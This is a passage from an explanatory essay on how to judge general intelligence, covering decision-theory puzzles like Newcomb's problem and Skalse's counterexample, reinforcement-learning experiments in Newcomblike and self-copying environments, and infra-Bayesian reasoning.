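Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They expect specialised systems to do best, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They think a system that also had to fold laundry would be worse at predicting protein shapes unless it developed specialised parts.

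This definition is broader than the human-centred ones, since a failure counts against an AI even if people would fail too. But the authors leave "useful" undefined. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria, and say that the choice hardly affects their argument. However, it almost entirely determines whether strange and hostile environments count. Measuring how fast a system learns doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose what it will learn.

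Hassabis still uses the older term, AGI. He said at Google's I/O conference in 2026 that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's article *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

### One strange task and one hostile task

To compare the five definitions, suppose a program that plans delivery routes well gets two new tasks. In the strange one, it has to find the longest route that visits each of 50 towns once. Even after practice, it finds shorter routes than it would by always driving to the farthest unvisited town. In the hostile one, it plays the two-button game and never wins.

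| Definition | Does failing at the longest route count? | Does losing the two-button game count? |
|---|---|---|
| No stupid behaviour in novel environments (Armstrong) | Yes, and it counts against people too | Yes, once the program has lost often enough to notice |
| Achieving goals under a chosen distribution (Goertzel) | As much as the distribution says | Hardly, unless the distribution includes people who have read the code |
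| Efficient learning within a human scope (Chollet) | Only if we value the task | Only if we value doing well against such opponents |
| Matching an educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No, since adults fail too | In principle, since an adult can win half the rounds, but ordinary tests wouldn't reveal it |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Only if long routes are useful | Yes if "any task humans can do" is meant literally |

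LeCun could cite finding the longest route as another human blind spot. Hassabis could reply that people also came up with the farthest-town rule and can follow it once they know it.

The literal reading in the last row creates a problem for Goldfeder and colleagues. A programmer could adapt the two-button game, as Legg adapted his construction, so that even a program that tosses coins wins at most half the rounds on average. A person who presses at random also wins half on average. No program can learn to exceed humans at the game built from its own code, so the definition is infeasible by the paper's own standard. The paper's abstract mentions only *important* tasks, which avoids the problem if we agree that the game is unimportant.

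Goertzel's distribution should give adversarial games much more weight if anyone can download the program and profit from beating it than if the developers keep the code secret. But if we adjust the weights for each program in this way, we can no longer compare the scores directly. A program that nobody bothers to attack could score higher than an equally capable one that attracts attackers.

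## Decision problems built to defeat a decision theory, and whether they are fair

A decision theory is a rule for choosing an action given what the agent believes and wants. Decision theories are easier to build problems against than programs are, because their rules are public, while an attacker needs a program's code. Anyone can work out what a theory's followers would do in different situations and look for one where they do badly. Philosophers have been writing such problems since at least 1969, and they still disagree about which ones count against a theory.

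### Three theories and how to defeat them

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three theories. They differ in what the agent imagines when it considers an action:

- In evidential decision theory, the agent imagines learning that it has taken the action and updates all its other beliefs to match. It picks the action that would be the best news.
- In causal decision theory, the agent imagines taking the action and changes only what the action would cause. Everything else stays as it is.
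- In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function. It imagines the function giving a different output and changes everything that depends on that output. This includes the choices of exact copies of the agent, and any forecast that somebody made by working through the same function.

The theories agree when an action causes everything it is correlated with, as in most everyday decisions. We can make one of them fail by making the payoff depend on something it leaves out or wrongly includes.

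Causal decision theory ignores correlations between an action and things the action doesn't cause. In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, in which ignoring them is expensive. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone.

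If the predictor is right with probability p, agents who take one box get $1,000,000 × p on average, and agents who take both get $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. One-boxers get more on average whenever p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

A causal theorist takes both boxes anyway. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. An evidential theorist takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the money is in it. A functional theorist also takes only the opaque box, because the agent's choice and the prediction come from the same calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators working on the same sum, where it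 makes no sense to imagine one showing a different answer while the other stays the same.

Causal decision theorists know that they end up poorer than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. In *Riches and Rationality*, Erica, a one-boxer, asks Chloe, a two-boxer, the traditional question, "why ain'cha rich?" Chloe answers that the comparison is unfair because Erica "had more money in front of" her. On this view, the predictor gave them different opportunities, and Chloe made the most of hers.

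The same method works against evidential decision theory, which takes too many correlations into account. In a problem called XOR Blackmail, a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Causal and functional theorists who get the letter refuse, but an evidential theorist pays, because paying would be strong evidence that the house is fine. Paying has no effect on whether there are termites, and it only means that she gets letters when her house is fine and loses $1,000 each time.

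### Death in Damascus

Newcomb's problem at least gives causal theorists a definite answer. In another problem, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down where to find him, using a perfect forecast of what he will do. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000.

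A functional decision theorist stays in Damascus, since Death will find him wherever he goes and staying saves $1,000. A causal decision theorist treats Death's location as fixed. If he expects to stay, he concludes that Death will be in Damascus and that he should flee. But once he expects to flee, he concludes that he should stay.

He can stop this loop by settling on probabilities at which both options look equally good, 50.05% for Damascus and 49.95% for Aleppo. If Death can also forecast how he resolves his uncertainty, he dies in either city, and about half the time he has also paid for the camel.

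Yudkowsky and Soares then offer him a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how it will land, so using it to choose a city would give him a 50% chance of survival. He turns it down because he treats his own choice as unrelated to Death's plans, and so calculates as if he already had about an even chance without the coin. Yet he also believes that without it Death will find him wherever he goes. By that belief the coin is worth half a million dollars to him, but following his theory, he won't pay $1 for it. This is more damaging to the theory than his dying in Damascus, since everybody dies there.

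### The adversarial offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a problem in which the agent can decline to take part. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would *not* buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

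Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the $3. On average, the box is worth $0.75 and he loses $0.25. Evidential and functional decision theorists buy nothing.

A causal theorist expects to profit from buying a box. Suppose he thinks there is a 40% chance that the seller predicted he would buy the left box, a 40% chance that she predicted the right one, and a 20% chance that she predicted neither. The left box is empty only if she predicted he would buy it, so he gives it a 60% chance of containing $3. His expected gain from buying it is $1.80 − $1 = $0.80. Whatever probabilities he assigns to her predictions, he must give at least one box at least a 50% chance of containing money, because at most one is empty. He therefore always expects to gain at least $0.50 from one of the boxes. Once he has paid, though, he agrees with the seller that the box he bought is probably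 empty.

This is like the two-button game with a third button for not playing. The seller doesn't need to be a very good predictor. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least a cent, and the seller still makes about a cent per sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that predicts people's moves from their past ones. Over about 2.2 million rounds, it won 61% more often than it lost.

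In a longer version, the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The causal theorist knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

Tossing a coin would help the buyer, as it helped in the two-button game. But orthodox causal decision theory doesn't require him to toss one, even when the boxes look equally good. The seller can also watch him and remove the money if he takes out a coin. Tossing it would then *cause* the boxes to be empty, so a causal theorist wouldn't do it and would face the original problem again.

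The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends a different version of the theory, in which an action must still look best when the agent chooses it. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz points out that buying a box never meets this condition, because the other box looks better as soon as the buyer has decided. Declining doesn't meet it either, since a buyer who declines has reason to think both boxes are full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than the evidential theorist.

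If she can foresee it, no option is stable. Schwarz thinks that declining is then intuitively better than buying, but has some sympathy for the view that rationality doesn't settle the choice. This version of the theory doesn't recommend losing money, but it may not recommend walking away even when that costs nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another repair, in which the buyer considers several sets of beliefs and judges each box by the least favourable one. The buyer would then decline, and could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

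### What makes a problem fair

Causal theorists can argue that someone can always write a problem that rewards a bad theory. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a rule that picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward agents who follow this rule and punish everyone else. Those agents would get rich, but nobody would take this as a reason to choose alphabetically.

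Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the alphabet problem is unfair, because it rewards agents for how they choose. They deny that Newcomb's problem is similar, because its predictor responds only to what agents choose and will fill the box for anyone who can be relied on to take only that box, whatever their reasons.

On one informal definition, a decision problem is fair if the agent's beliefs about it are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. It is fair to pay $10 to anyone who says "apple" rather than "pear", but not to pay only those whose reason for saying it is that "apple" comes first in the alphabet. It is also unfair to pay people for what they would do in some other problem, for example by giving a million dollars to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

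Behaviour here includes what the agent *would* do. In one of their examples, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts the victim would pay. Causal and evidential theorists would pay once the program was running, so she blackmails them. A functional theorist would refuse and is usually left alone. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a functional theorist to pay 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 a payer always loses. If she made this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, a functional theorist would pay too.

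Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do best in every problem. They argue that there may still be one that does at least as well as its rivals in every *fair* problem, and they had not found an intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory loses. If such a theory exists, we could stop counting some defeats against an agent without excusing its failures on every difficult problem.

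### Skalse's counterexample

In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) argues that no theory can meet this standard. Let XDT be any decision theory. An agent may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The agent knows that the opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and contains $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it.

Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one action. The possibilities are then as follows:

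| What XDT permits | Opaque box | A follower of XDT gets | The best choice gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |
| Only a coin toss between them | Empty | $500 on average | $1,000 |

In the first two rows, a rival theory that recommends the opposite of XDT earns $1,000 more. If XDT permits either box, some of its followers will take the transparent one and do as well as anybody. But others can follow it just as faithfully and leave with nothing, so following XDT doesn't guarantee the best result. We could patch the theory by adding "and in this problem, take the transparent box", but someone could then build a similar problem for the patched theory, filling the boxes according to what *it* permits.

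This has the same form as Legg's construction, which runs a learner and does the opposite, except that here randomising doesn't help. In the discussion below *Identity and quining in UDT*, an online post about a similar problem, someone describes a game that penalises agents for making the same choice as a simulated follower of XDT. If XDT picks every option with equal probability, all agents do equally well. But in Skalse's problem, a theory that permits a coin toss between the boxes permits taking the opaque one, which is therefore empty.

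The problem also seems fair. The agent can win it, since the better choice is available and followers of a rival theory make it. The payoffs don't depend on which theory the agent follows, because somebody could set up the boxes before knowing who would come, and anyone who takes the same box gets the same money. Chloe's complaint doesn't apply, because followers of XDT and of its rivals face identical boxes. Whoever sets up the boxes only has to work out what XDT permits, not predict the agent, and this must be possible if people are to use XDT.

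Skalse considers several replies. One is to call the problem unfair, but that requires a principle that excludes the problem, and it isn't obvious what that principle would be.

We could instead say that followers of different theories face different problems because they have different beliefs. An agent who knows that it follows XDT can learn something about the opaque box from its own choice, while a follower of another theory can't. Skalse distinguishes situations that work the same way physically, situations that look the same to the agents, and situations in which the agents have the same beliefs. Here only the beliefs differ. If we require all three kinds of equivalence, the counterexample fails, but so do some familiar comparisons. An evidential and a causal theorist who know their own theories can each predict what they will do in Newcomb's problem, and so infer what is in the box.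 They would then face different problems too, and one-boxers could no longer cite their winnings as evidence for their theory.

Another reply is that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box even though the opaque one contains more, because its followers get $1,000 and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. But a follower of another theory who takes the opaque box doesn't seem to be making a mistake, so what is rational would depend on which theory a person already follows. Skalse doesn't see how to make sense of this, and suspects it amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

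Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated a case like this in a footnote. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona, their functional decision theorist. Fiona always loses, while Carl, the causal decision theorist, may win. They consider this unfair to Fiona and suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a game that punishes acting like *Carl*. They admit they don't know how to find the matching game in general.

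For Skalse's boxes, we get the matching game just by changing which theory determines the contents. No theory can guarantee its followers more than $1,000 in its own version. Functional decision theory reaches this limit, because its followers see that they get $1,000 if it forbids the opaque box and nothing if it permits it. Causal decision theory has the same trouble as in Damascus. If it forbids the opaque box, the box contains $2,000 and its followers should want it, but if it permits the box, the box is empty and they shouldn't. We can therefore still learn something about a theory from the problem, as long as we don't compare its followers with people whose own theory doesn't determine what is in the box.

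### When thinking more makes an agent poorer

Agent Simulates Predictor, Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, is harder to classify than Skalse's problem, which has a fixed payoff for each action. The agent has much more computing power than the predictor. It can simulate the predictor, find out what is in the opaque box, and take both boxes, which is worth $1,000 more whatever it finds. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason that a powerful agent will do this. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent that couldn't run the simulation might have taken only the opaque box and received $1,000,000.

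*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* puts this in mathematical terms. The agent and the predictor look for proofs about each other, one using Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for whole numbers) and the other using ZFC (the stronger axioms that underlie most of mathematics). The agent looks for a proof that some action will earn it $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

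Suppose the predictor searches the proofs of Peano arithmetic without a length limit, and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a certain length. The agent can't check the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the agent takes one box. It therefore takes one box and gets the million. If they swap methods, the agent's search has no limit, so it can follow the predictor's search to the end and learn what is in the box before it finds any reason to leave the $1,000. The predictor can prove that this will happen, so it leaves the box empty.

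In this problem, it is hard to separate rewarding a choice from rewarding the way an agent makes it, though the distinction was clear enough in the alphabet example. The rules don't mention the agent's algorithm, and the predictor only tries to forecast a choice, as in Newcomb's problem, so the setup looks fair. But what the predictor can forecast depends on how the agent thinks. Suppose one agent takes one box for a simple reason, and another does so after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. They make the same choice, but possibly only the first finds money in the box.

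The *Agent Simulates Predictor* page on LessWrong, an online forum where people developed many of these ideas, lists a post on whether the problem is fair. In discussing that question, Wei Dai, who proposed an earlier relative of functional decision theory, doubted that we need to answer it. He saw little reason to define a class of fair problems that excludes Agent Simulates Predictor, since it doesn't seem impossible for a theory to do well on it without doing worse elsewhere. He suggested looking for the theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems that we, or our AIs, will actually face.

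One participant replied that such classes have been useful for theory, because different ideas of fairness had led people to different decision theories. Another described how to make the problem fair by having the agent and the predictor play many times, with the predictor learning from earlier rounds. The agent's policy would then determine the forecast, whatever code produces the policy.

Wei Dai's point seems right if we want to judge agents. A class of fair problems can help explain why a theory fails, but an agent still bears its losses on unfair problems. Anyone who bargains with a less powerful party could meet something like Agent Simulates Predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses a game in which a person and an agent that can simulate the person each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars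 they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The person writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this. The agent does, and its best response is to write 1.

### Rocks that win at bargaining

A more general argument uses a nearly identical game to show that every agent is irrational in some situation, if being rational means winning. Suppose the opponent follows a logical decision theory, a family that includes functional decision theory. A rock with "$9" painted on it gets $9, because the opponent sees that the rock's demand is fixed and asks for only $1. If a second logical theorist replaces the rock, the two players are in the same position, so each can expect at most $5. The rock therefore does better against a logical theorist than another logical theorist would.

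We can apply this to any agent. If the agent always gives in to a $9 rock, we have it play against a copy of itself, where it averages at most $5 but the rock would get $9 in its place. If it sometimes refuses to give in, we have it play against the rock, where an agent that always asks for $1 would do better.

Defenders of logical decision theories reply that the game isn't fair. The opponent gives in to a $9 demand from a real rock, but not to the same demand from somebody who has decided to behave like a rock to get the money, so its response depends on the reason for the demand. Critics answer that it is strange to call the game unfair when the opponent is simply another follower of the theory. If a game against such an opponent is outside the fair class, the theory's success in that class is little evidence of how its followers will deal with each other.

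An agent could give in to demands for $9 only 55% of the time. A rock would then average $4.95, less than the $5 from an equal split, so nobody would gain by imitating it. But the agent would average only $0.55 against a real rock, when it could have had $1 by always giving in. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of its opponents are rocks and how many are people who would pretend to be rocks if it paid. A decision theory can specify how to use that information, but the agent has to find it out.

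### Ninety-nine agents of one kind

Wei Dai also proposed a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which functional decision theory and its relatives seem to lose to causal decision theory. In each game, two players choose whether to cooperate. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. The players are 99 logical theorists and one causal theorist, who play each other once without knowing which kind of opponent they have.

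Yudkowsky (2016) makes the comparison more exact in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* by having each type of agent face the same 98 logical theorists. A logical theorist reasons that the others will choose as it does, so it cooperates and gets 196 points rather than the 98 it would get if they all defected. The causal theorist doesn't expect its choice to affect the others, so it defects and gets 294 points.

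Yudkowsky gives two reasons not to see this as a success for causal decision theory. First, a logical theorist with slightly different code, whose choices weren't correlated with the others', could also refuse and get 294 points, so the advantage comes from being different and not from causal reasoning. That theorist would still do better than the causal theorist in Newcomb's problem. Second, the tournament is unfair to the ordinary logical theorist. If it refuses to cooperate, 98 opponents refuse too, whereas they go on cooperating if the causal theorist refuses.

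In an example from Yudkowsky, a causal decision theorist and a logical decision theorist each come across a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, a predictor bombed an orphanage if the logical theorist's algorithm would pick the bill up. The causal theorist takes the money and says that anyone passing could have had it. The logical theorist leaves it there. They disagree about whether they faced the same problem, because they disagree about whether a forecast already made can be a consequence of the choice.

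Whether a problem is fair seems to depend on the decision theory, which makes fairness less useful for settling the dispute. To decide whether two agents had the same options, we need an account of what would have happened if they had chosen differently, and each theory has its own. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about dominance, the principle that one should never take an action if another is sometimes better and never worse. Both sides accept the principle, but in Newcomb's problem it supports taking both boxes if we hold the forecast fixed and one box if we let the forecast change with the choice.

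Yudkowsky concedes that the bill, taken at face value, refutes the claim that logical theorists get rich in every problem that is fair to causal theorists, and in others too. He also concedes that the tournament is in some sense a natural situation, since a programmer who knew that most other agents cooperated for logical reasons would have some reason to build an agent that didn't.

### From a sound theory to a capable agent

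Some of these problems are stronger evidence against a decision theory than others, mostly for reasons other than fairness. The adversarial offer counts against the buyer's theory without any comparison to people who follow a rival theory. Using his own theory, the buyer can work out on Monday that he should expect to lose money on Tuesday if he follows its advice. He could avoid that loss for free, but the theory has him pay $0.20 to avoid it. Oesterheld and Conitzer contrast this with problems that reward people for using another theory, which don't make anyone give up money they could have kept. Skalse's boxes don't either, since a follower of XDT who takes the transparent box leaves $1,000 richer.

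Even a clear failure of this kind may not matter much to an agent that never meets a predictor. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a defender of causal decision theory who compares their test to judging a car by how it drives underwater. They answer that we would still want a theory for predictable agents, such as AI systems running a known program. And people who can make money from a mistake have an incentive to look for agents that make it. Many people would gain by selling empty boxes to an agent that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but the agent may lose almost nothing in its lifetime from Newcomb's problem itself, because nobody gains by offering it a million dollars.

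A decision theory covers only part of what a general intelligence has to do. In all these stories, the narrator tells the agent that a predictor exists, how accurate its forecasts are and what the payoffs will be. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar assumption in their comparison by giving each agent a simple and accurate model of the problem. Someone offered two boxes by a real stranger would have to judge whether the stranger was a predictor or a fraud, and a mistake there could do more harm than using the wrong decision theory. A delivery program that solved every problem in this section could still be unable to do useful work in a kitchen.

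Functional decision theory depends especially heavily on this help. Causal decision theory requires an agent to know what causes what, and there are established methods for learning that from observation and experiment. Functional decision theory also requires the agent to know which things depend on the output of its own decision procedure. In the thought experiments, the agent is given a diagram of these dependencies, so it doesn't have to work them out. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working them out from evidence as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. To do so, an agent would need to distinguish a forecast of its own behaviour from all the other things that happen to be correlated with what it does.

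## Experiments where the environment depends on the agent's policy

Unlike the agents in the thought experiments, a learning program usually isn't told about predictors and has to work out what to do from its rewards. Researchers have put ordinary learning programs into environments modelled on Newcomb's problem, and into others that run a copy of the program, to see what they learn.

### A careful car with a reputation

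These environments don't need a perfect predictor. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, describe a self-driving car that should arrive quickly and avoid collisions. Suppose its makers test careful and aggressive driving by having the car choose between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. If careful days prevent enough accidents to outweigh the longer journeys, the makers will choose careful driving for every car they sell.

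Once these cars are common, other drivers learn that the cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Journeys take much longer than they did in the test, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports of people bullying cautious self-driving cars.

The makers needed to compare two policies, but their test compared two actions under a single policy, which was to choose between them at random. The other drivers needed only a rough idea of how such cars behave, and didn't have to predict any particular manoeuvre. They didn't have to respond rationally either, which is one reason Bell and colleagues don't simply treat these situations as games between rational players.

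Their formal model, the Newcomblike decision process, is a standard reinforcement learning environment except that the rewards and the next state can depend on the agent's action probabilities as well as on the action it takes. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows that the agent takes one box with probability p, and fills the opaque box with probability p. Taking one box gives a reward of 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, and taking both gives 15 or 5. Taking both therefore gives 5 more whatever p is. But the agent's average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to always take one box, which gives 10 per round, compared with 5 for always taking both.

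This predictor has access to the agent's action probabilities but not to the action the agent randomly selects. If it predicted the action itself with a fixed accuracy, the environment would be ordinary. The box would usually be full when the agent took only that box, and a standard learner could discover this by trial and error.

### What a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners such as Q-learning, which increasingly choose the action with the highest estimated value. Such a learner can settle on a policy only if it is *ratifiable*, meaning that when the agent follows the policy, no other action would be better than the ones it takes.

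Always taking both boxes is ratifiable because the opaque box is then always empty, so taking both gives a reward of 5 and taking only the opaque box would give nothing. Always taking only the opaque box is not, because that box is then always full and taking both would give 15 instead of 10.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Suppose it starts by taking one box nearly every time. Its occasional experiments with two boxes pay 5 more, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the estimates for both actions fall, but the estimate for two-boxing stays higher. The learner ends up earning half what it earned at the start, although it followed its evidence at every step. A learner that stops exploring early can get stuck on one-boxing and do better,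 because it never finds out that two boxes would pay more.

The best policy is sometimes ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, if Death knows the traveller's probabilities but not the result of his coin toss, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and no policy does better. Some value-based learners also learn to play the three moves in rock-paper-scissors with equal probability against an opponent who knows their policy. So a learner may cope with an adversary and still do badly in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor isn't trying to make it lose.

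An environment can also have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. Suppose two players follow the same policy and get 2 points each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, because a player who tried *a* would usually get nothing. A learner that settles on *b* gets half the available reward.

### Learners that never settle

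If the agent can randomise, and rewards and transitions change gradually with its probabilities, at least one ratifiable policy exists. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) notes that a causal decision theorist who can't randomise may have none.

Even when a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may be unable to reach it. An "epsilon-greedy" learner takes the action that currently looks best, apart from occasional random exploration. It can't settle in Death in Damascus because it never gives the two cities equal probabilities. A "softmax" learner can, since it gives every action some probability and favours those with higher estimated value, more strongly as a setting called the temperature falls over time. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which softmax learners fail too. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose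 all three equally often, and a learner that gets close to this policy learns to move away again.

Their simulations include a milder version of Death in Damascus, in which escaping Death is worth 10, dying in Aleppo 5 and dying in Damascus 0. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The researchers ran softmax learners for 5,000 rounds, repeating this at least 20,000 times for each of many cooling speeds. The learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

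In another simulation, learners played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each move with the same probability as they did. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five runs with each type of learner, none seemed to settle. The epsilon-greedy learners kept changing the move they played most, and took longer to change each time. Bell and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that such learners never settle in this game.

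A learner that never settles on a policy can still earn good rewards. In this game, a player who always chooses rock always draws, because the opponent also always chooses rock. No policy does better, but this one isn't ratifiable, since paper would beat the opponent's rock. The only ratifiable policy is to choose the three moves equally often, which loses 3 points per round on average and is the worst policy in the game. An epsilon-greedy learner that explores 1% of the time loses only about 0.09 points per round while it has a favourite move.

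Bell and colleagues mention learners that estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions, a change similar to measuring policy regret instead of standard regret. Earlier studies showed that these learners converge to the best policy among those they consider, but it is unclear how practical this approach would be in complicated environments.

### Environments that run a copy of the agent

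An environment can also respond to what the agent would do in situations that haven't occurred. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, built a library of "extended environments" that can do this. Each of them receives the agent's program and uses it as follows:

1. It creates an untrained copy of the agent.
2. It trains the copy on a history that may differ from the real one, for example with every reward set to zero.
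3. It checks what the copy would do next, and bases the real agent's reward on the answer.

In one of these environments, Tempting Button, each room has a 25% chance of containing a button. If there is one, the agent gets 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. If there is no button, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent as if there were a button, and the agent gets −1 if the copy pushes it and 1 if it doesn't. Pushing a button doesn't lower later rewards, but an agent that pushes every button averages −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages 0.5.

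Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learners for 100,000 turns each and repeated the test five times. The learners were a simple Q-learner, a version of Q-learning with a neural network (DQN), and two methods that adjust the policy directly (A2C and PPO).

| Agent | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Never pushes | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin at each button | 0 |
| PPO | −0.242 |
| Q-learner | −0.449 |
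| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| Always pushes | −0.5 |

All four agents did worse than tossing a coin. Bell and colleagues' theorem explains why the Q-learner and DQN wouldn't settle on the best policy, which is to leave the buttons alone. That policy isn't ratifiable, because pushing a button always gives an immediate reward 2 higher than not pushing it. The theorem doesn't cover A2C or PPO, but they failed too.

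This is stronger evidence of a limitation than losing the two-button game, because the rule is the same for every agent, it wasn't built from any particular learner, and a very simple policy succeeds. Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent would have to think about its own hypothetical behaviour to see why it gets punished in empty rooms. But experimenting might be enough, since an agent that left every button alone for a hundred turns would find that empty rooms had started to give a reward of 1 instead of −1.

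The experiments also tested a modification called a reality check. The modified agent looks through its history to see whether it would have taken the actions recorded there. If not, it repeats its first action from then on. In an ordinary environment it behaves exactly like the original agent, because its real history always passes the check.

The modification makes a difference in an environment that rewards the agent for doing what it would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. An ordinary learner's behaviour depends on its rewards, so the altered history soon contains actions that it wouldn't have taken. The copy then freezes, and the environment starts to reward the real agent for repeating its first action, which is easy to learn.

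Alexander and colleagues combined this environment with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They also combined CartPole with an environment that rewarded the agent for acting as if its learning rate, which controls how strongly new experience changes the agent, were half the true value. In ten runs of 10,000 attempts each at the balancing task, the reality check significantly improved the scores of both DQN and PPO in both combinations. This doesn't mean that the agents had learned something about themselves, because their programmers had made the copies easier to predict, and somebody could write another environment that punishes an agent whose copy freezes.

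The team also proposes extending universal intelligence to include these environments, still giving more weight to simpler ones. Two agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment can then have different scores, because an environment could base rewards on what each would do immediately after an action that neither ever takes. The scores still depend on the choice of reference machine, and not every such test is fair in the sense used for decision problems. Tempting Button rewards agents for what they would choose, but the learning-rate test also depends on how they work internally.

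### Preparing for the worst

A Bayesian agent could handle Tempting Button if one of its hypotheses described the rule, but an agent's hypotheses are unlikely to cover everything it might meet. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example of a forecaster that predicts very badly because its hypotheses leave out the truth. The forecaster assumes that a coin has some fixed bias, but the coin actually lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. At the end of each long run, the forecaster thinks the side that has just been coming up is about twice as likely as the other. The other side then comes up on every toss for a run twice as long.

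*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020) introduced infra-Bayesianism, an attempt to reason with incomplete hypotheses. Vanessa is the Kosoy who described the mirror-image traps. A hypothesis might specify only that every other bit is 0. It then represents the set of all probability distributions in which this is true, without assigning probabilities to them. The agent values each policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, as if an opponent called Murphy chose the world after seeing the policy, and picks the policy with the highest value. The agent can still assign ordinary probabilities to different hypotheses if it has grounds for them.

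Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet. Omega, who is good at predicting people, has two yes-or-no questions and asks one of them. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has a 50% chance on either question and that his answer doesn't affect the truth, so he accepts. But Omega asks a question Bob will get wrong if there is one, so Bob wins only if he would get both right, which has a 25% chance. He loses about 48 cents per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, doesn't assume anything about how Omega picks the question. Every bet has a negative expected value in the worst case, so she declines, which is the right response to the adversarial offer.

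Learning from observations requires an additional rule. Diffractor and Vanessa describe an agent that sees the result of a fair coin flip before saying "heads" or "tails". In one possible world, the agent gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads". The agent plans to say "tails" if it sees tails, but the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what can still happen, both answers earn 0 in the worst case.

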